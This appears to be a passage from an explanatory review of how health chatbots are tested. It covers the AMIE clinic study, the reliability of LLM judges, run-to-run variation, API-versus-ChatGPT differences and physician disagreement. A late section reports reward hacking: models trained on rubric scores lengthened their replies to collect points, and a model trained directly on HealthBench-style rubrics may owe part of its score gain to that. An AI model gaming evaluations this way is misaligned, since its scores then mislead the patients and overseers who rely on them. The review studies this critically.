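The patients were a selected group too. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, so the study didn't test the decision that most participants in the Oxford experiment got wrong. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer, and English was their primary language. They were generally younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the research, and many of the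 researchers work for Google.

### Does it help if the chatbot leads the conversation?

In the Oxford experiment, users decided what to ask and when to stop. AMIE instead guides the patient through five phases:

1. It asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. It takes a history, choosing questions according to the diagnoses it is considering and the information it still lacks.
3. It asks further questions to confirm or rule out those diagnoses, then summarises what it has understood and invites corrections.
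4. It presents possible diagnoses and next steps to discuss with a provider.
5. It checks that the patient has understood and answers questions until the patient ends the conversation.

This structure should reduce the first loss in the Oxford experiment. A chatbot working this way would probably have asked the participant with gallstones where it hurt, and the summary would have given users a chance to correct a misunderstanding. The structure would help less with the second loss, because the patient still gets a list of possible diagnoses. In Boston, patients had an appointment with someone who could choose from that list, so they didn't have to do it on their own.

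The two studies can't show how much of the difference was due to who led the conversation, because AMIE also used a newer model, its users had real symptoms, and a physician was watching. A fair test would randomly assign people to two versions of the same model, one that leads and one that waits for questions, and compare the decisions people make. Sayres and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini in a similar way, but measured people's satisfaction rather than their decisions.

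Asking more questions doesn't necessarily correct a wrong first impression. AMIE kept a list of possible diagnoses during the conversation, so Brodeur and colleagues could examine how it changed. When AMIE ended up with the right diagnosis, its list was already much more accurate after the first turn than when it ended up wrong, and the list improved with further questions. When AMIE ended up wrong, the list didn't improve, but AMIE's confidence still rose. A patient who had answered a long series of sensible questions would have no way to tell which of these had happened.

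Questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants felt better understood and were more satisfied when the assistant asked clarifying questions, but they spent less time checking its replies and were more likely to accept them unchanged, including wrong ones. If patients react the same way, they could trust a chatbot's advice about doses more than they should because it asked about their allergies. The supervisors in the clinic study also warned against relying too much on AMIE, and a patient using a chatbot at home has no supervisor to correct it.

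### What people do after the conversation

Few studies follow people long enough to find out whether they act on a chatbot's advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a literature review, found ten studies on symptom assessment and self-care, most of which relied on what people reported about their views and use. In experiments, participants said they would be less likely to follow advice from a chatbot than from a physician, but the researchers generally didn't observe what participants did.

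*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free public symptom checker, from January to August 2025. Users chose between a structured questionnaire and a conversation with an LLM-based version, so any difference between the two groups could also come from the kind of people who prefer each one. The users were real people with their own symptoms, but the logs record only what they intended to do next.

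Cotte and colleagues examined both what patients intended to do after using an AI symptom self-assessment tool and the care they actually received. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) reports that the tool reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of healthcare. This is more useful evidence than intentions alone, but results from a dedicated symptom tool may not apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

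Google is testing its system in a randomised study across the US with Included Health, a virtual care company. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* lists the study as ongoing. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes the earlier Boston study as an initial step meant to demonstrate safety. The new study should provide the comparison group that the Boston study lacked.

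## How far can the measurements be trusted?

Most scores for health chatbots come from an LLM judge that grades one reply to each question against an answer or criteria written by physicians. The judge may miss a fault, the chatbot may answer differently next time, and another physician might have written different criteria. Developers have often replaced the tested model by the time the results come out.

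### What LLM judges overlook

A reply can be accurate and still leave out a warning the patient needs. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether LLM judges notice such omissions. The study used 1,281 conversations from HealthBench and 540 replies from MedExpert, a dataset in which clinicians recorded what each reply left out and how harmful that could be. The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM 70B, and GPT-5 Mini.

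The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen complete reply higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two complete replies score 5 and 3, and two incomplete ones score 4 and 3. Of the four possible pairs, the judge gets two right and one wrong, and ties on one, so the AUC is 2.5 ÷ 4, or 0.625. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average.

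| Instructions to the judge | AUC on MedExpert | AUC on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rate completeness from 1 to 3 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Rate completeness from 1 to 5 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.53–0.66 |
| Use a checklist | 0.50–0.51 (judge's own checklist) | 0.85–0.93 (physicians' checklist) |

Without a physician's checklist, the judges did at best slightly better than chance. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all replies to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

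Even when a judge and a clinician both called a reply incomplete, they named the same omission in only 24.6% of cases. They partly agreed in 45.2% and gave entirely different reasons in 30.2%. In one example, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged the lack of a list of complications that make exercise unsafe. A developer who followed the judge's advice would have made the reply longer without adding the clinician's warning.

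The MedExpert results are more reliable than the HealthBench results. DeLucia and colleagues had no direct clinician verdicts for HealthBench, so they had GPT-4.1 mark a prepared answer against the physicians' criteria and treated the result as the clinicians' view. The high AUC in the last row therefore shows that models agree with each other about a given checklist, not that they agree with clinicians. GPT-5 Mini also compared the reasons, so those percentages are rough. The strongest current models might be better judges.

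### Checking a stated criterion

Judges look much better when they only have to decide whether a reply meets a criterion. HealthBench's developers collected physicians' decisions on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against these decisions. It agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other (55–75% of the time in both cases).

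Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". It penalizes a judge that always gives the more common answer. Physicians marked the criteria as met 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" but 0 for "not met", giving a macro F1 of 0.44.

Other judges get similar results. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the openly available Gemma 4 31B scored 0.698 on the same physician decisions, and the physicians scored 0.672. On a smaller part of the data, Hisada and colleagues measured 0.667–0.674 for their judges and 0.728 for physicians. On the Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.76 and a specially developed judge averaged 0.83.

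Yang and colleagues tested six judges on MedMT-Bench, the test of long medical conversations, and found that they agreed with human markers much more often when given specific test points for each case. Agreement was between 38% and 41% without these test points and between 85% and 92% with them. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, went from 41.09% to 91.94%. One test point is whether the chatbot understood that "gentle collagen booster" meant bakuchiol, a skincare ingredient from earlier in the conversation, so the judge no longer has to work out what the user meant.

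The gain is suspiciously large, though. Human markers passed about 47% of replies from the seven main models, so a judge that passed every reply would have agreed with them about 47% of the time, more often than any of the six judges did without test points. Something else may have been wrong with the setup without test points, such as the instructions or the form of the verdict. The result with test points is more convincing, because Gemini's total for each model was within 3.3 percentage points of the human total, and Yang and colleagues found no sign that Gemini favoured its own replies.

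The poor results on completeness are compatible with the good ones on HealthBench and MedMT-Bench because LLM judges are fairly good at checking a stated criterion but bad at detecting an omission that nobody has pointed out. A checklist helps only if it includes the right items. When the judges in the completeness study generated their own checklists, they did no better than chance.

### Errors that the criteria don't cover

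A judge with good criteria can still miss an error that the physicians didn't anticipate. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this by planting errors in replies by OpenAI's o3 to 500 HealthBench questions. They used 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and false reassurance, and left the rest of each reply unchanged. In a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered replies, clinical reviewers judged 80.3% of the time that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

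The most common result was the same score for both versions of a reply. In one example, a reply with a hundredfold overdose scored the same as the safe version. The AUC was 0.599 on HealthBench and close to chance on HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per question, compared with about 11 in HealthBench.

Judges did best with errors the physicians could foresee, such as failing to send someone to hospital. They did badly with wrong doses, even though clinicians agreed that these were serious. A physician can write the criterion "recommends emergency care" in advance, but can't list every wrong number a chatbot might produce. The same problem affects coherence. In the warfarin conversation, whoever wrote the rubric for the back pain question would have to remember the warning from turn 2 and add a criterion against ibuprofen.

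Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim against web search results. Among 380 pairs with tied scores, this caught roughly 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original replies. Nobody had checked whether those replies were free of errors, so some of the flags may have been correct. The planted errors show that a high rubric score is weak evidence that a reply contains no dangerous error, but not how often chatbots make such errors on their own.

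### Why one run is not enough

LLMs usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can lead to different advice. Suppose one chatbot always gets the same seven of ten questions right, while another has a 70% chance of getting each question right. The first scores 70% every time. The second averages 70%, but in about three out of ten runs it scores at most 50% or at least 90%. A single run isn't enough to tell them apart, although users of the second chatbot can't rely on its answer to any of the questions.

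Rare errors are even easier to miss. If a chatbot fails to recognise a particular emergency in one of every ten replies, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰).

Models can give different answers to the same case when it is repeated. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) asked 22 OpenAI models to choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care for 45 real cases, repeating each case ten times per model. On 20 of the 45 cases, o4-mini-high was right in some runs and wrong in others. GPT-5 recognised the two emergencies in 17 or 18 of 20 attempts, depending on whether it used reasoning. GPT-4.5 was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times on every case, so consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *ALLMTS* (2026), another triage test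 with ten runs, a model with web search changed its answer in 13 of 50 cases.

Averaging over many questions reduces the variation between runs but doesn't remove it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tested whether models could support clinical claims with exact quotations, ran its whole test three times. GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7. If two models each take such a test once, a five-point difference between them may be due to chance.

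LLM judges also vary, but perhaps less than the chatbots they mark. In a spot check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one LLM judge gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) repeated each patient's review ten times and found that the reviewing system's scores varied about five times as much as the judge's scores. Researchers with a limited budget would therefore often learn more from asking the chatbot again than from marking the same reply twice.

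### The same model in ChatGPT and outside it

Most researchers send questions to ChatGPT's underlying model through an API, a connection for software, rather than use the ChatGPT website, because copying thousands of replies by hand is slow. In September, Pu, Chang and colleagues examined whether the website and the API give the same replies (*Challenges of Auditing*, 2026). They took 50 patients' questions from an online consultation service and asked each one three times per setting, always in a new conversation without memory or medical records.

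| Setting | Average length in words | Replies that asked for information | Overlap in medical content between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, API | 268 | 54.0% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | 377 | 76.0% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.3, ChatGPT Health | 373 | 91.3% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4, API | 425 | 76.7% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4, ChatGPT | 451 | 52.0% | 0.59 |

The last column covers the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals mentioned in a reply but not in the question. Overlap is the number of items that two replies share, divided by the number that appear in either. If one reply suggests a blood test, a scan and physiotherapy, and the next suggests a blood test, a scan and a painkiller, they share two of four items, so their overlap is 0.5.

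Medical content differed only slightly more between the API and ChatGPT than between repeated runs in the same setting. For GPT-5.3, the overlap was 0.62 between settings and 0.65 within them. The setting had no significant effect on the levels of care that replies mentioned, such as self-care or an emergency department. For these features, asking each question only once was a bigger problem than asking through the API.

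The setting had a much larger effect on whether the model asked for information. An API test would have understated how often GPT-5.3 asked in ChatGPT and overstated how often GPT-5.4 did. This seriously limits tests of context seeking, and researchers can't apply a fixed correction because the error ran in opposite directions for the two models. GPT-5.4 classified the replies, so the exact percentages may be slightly off.

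Possible causes of the difference include OpenAI's own instructions to the model, extra software and different default settings. Outsiders can't examine all of these, and the API requests had no system prompt. The difference could be larger in everyday use, where ChatGPT may also have memories and medical records. ChatGPT Health didn't activate for eight of the 50 questions, and all eight concerned someone other than the user. Pu and colleagues want regulators to make companies give researchers access to the version that consumers use.

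### Physicians' answers as the standard

*ThReadMed-QA* marks chatbots against verified professionals' short replies on Reddit. They answer real patients, which is an advantage over invented exam answers. But a volunteer on a forum can't examine the patient or read the medical record, and has no duty to mention everything. A chatbot could leave out a warning without losing marks if the physician left it out too. The judge might also treat good advice as an error, such as an extra test that the physician hadn't considered.

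Kopka and colleagues also used cases from an online community, but two physicians independently rated the urgency of each case and discussed any disagreement. Their ratings are a better standard than one forum reply, but they could still be wrong. The physicians chose self-care for 13 cases, and in three of these, none of the 22 models ever did. The models may all be too cautious, or the physicians may have underestimated the urgency of those three cases.

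Physicians also disagree when they mark replies. In the HealthBench data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, they were split in 22.5% of cases. Most of the variation in their marks depended on the particular combination of conversation, reply and criterion. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of it, so the disagreement was not mainly due to some being stricter than others.

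Missing information was one of the few things that clearly made physicians more likely to disagree. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the uncertainty was purely medical and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Context seeking was the theme with the most disagreement, at 30.0%. Scores for asking the right questions are therefore based on a standard that physicians agree on less than most others.

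These disagreements can change a score considerably. On the Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria (kappa 0.51), and their scores for the same reply differed by an average of 0.235 on a scale where full marks are 1. Many of these differences will cancel out in an average over hundreds of conversations, but the score for a single conversation is weak evidence of the reply's quality.

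Physicians disagree about which care to offer as well as about how to mark chatbots. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), physicians' ratings of which preventive care to offer varied more than the models' ratings, especially when the appointment was short. A test that accepts only one physician's priorities will sometimes penalise a chatbot for agreeing with another physician. Researchers could avoid this by publishing how many physicians accepted each reply, or by reporting results separately for cases where the physicians agreed.

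### Do longer replies get better marks?

A reply can meet most positive criteria by mentioning something, so a longer reply has more chances to earn points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked models as they trained on such scores. In the HealthBench experiment, replies grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. In a related experiment, longer replies met more of the criteria for including something, but not more of those for leaving something out. This is a correlation, but one would expect it if models learn to cover every possible point.

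HealthBench Professional therefore deducts points for length:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (characters beyond 2,000)

A reply of 5,000 characters loses 0.088, or almost nine points out of 100, which could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

The adjustment discourages padding, but it also gives developers a reason to optimize for length. *MDIA* describes a system instructed to cut wordy passages but keep doses and warning signs, which shortened its average reply from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. That alone would reduce the average deduction by nearly five points. Patients would probably welcome the shorter replies if nothing important was missing. But the formula only counts characters, so a necessary warning lowers the score as much as a polite introduction of the same length. In the paper's data, replies under 2,000 characters had the lowest scores because they left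 out required content.

Length also complicates comparisons between settings. GPT-5.3's replies were about 40% longer in ChatGPT than through the API, so the version consumers see might score higher on a rubric that doesn't adjust for length, even if the main advice were the same.

Developers can also train a model directly for this kind of test. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), a medical model from the South Korean company NAVER learned partly from rubric scores on simulated consultations. Its score on the hard HealthBench conversations rose from 23.8 to 51.5, the highest unadjusted score in the comparison. Its results on four multiple-choice tests stayed the same or improved slightly. Some of the HealthBench gain may be real, because the training encouraged the model to ask for missing context. But it's impossible to tell from the score how much of the gain would benefit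 patients and how much came from learning to score well on rubrics.

### How quickly results age

Pu and colleagues had 38 days to collect their main data, between an update to GPT-5.3 on 16 March and the release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April. When they added ChatGPT Health in August, GPT-5.4 was no longer available in ChatGPT, so they could test only GPT-5.3. The study came out a month later, when both models were old.

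A model's name may not identify which version researchers tested, and a review can't recover that detail if the original study didn't report it. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, notes that "GPT-4" referred to several versions. Between March and June 2023, its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Zhang criticised a review of mental health studies for combining results under such names. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), in *Authors' Reply*, agreed that versions can behave differently, but said they had recorded the version and test date wherever the original studies gave them.

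Old results often make current chatbots look worse than they are, as with the gap between English and other languages, but not always. In the test by Kopka and colleagues, the most accurate model was o1-mini, from 2024, which was right 74% of the time. GPT-5.2 with reasoning, from December 2025, was right only 52% of the time. In all but one of its 217 errors, it recommended care that was too urgent, so the newer model may simply be more cautious.

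The best way to find out whether a weakness remains is to give an old and a new model the same questions, with the same judge and several runs each. Comparing a new score with a published one is less reliable, because the judge may have changed as well. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma 4 31B judged question-specific criteria more leniently than GPT-4.1, and therefore didn't compare its scores with published ones. Scores also depend on a model's settings. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 22.8 on the hard HealthBench conversations with little reasoning and 30.0 with a lot. To make later comparisons possible, researchers need to publish the exact model version, the date, the settings and whether they used the API or the consumer product.
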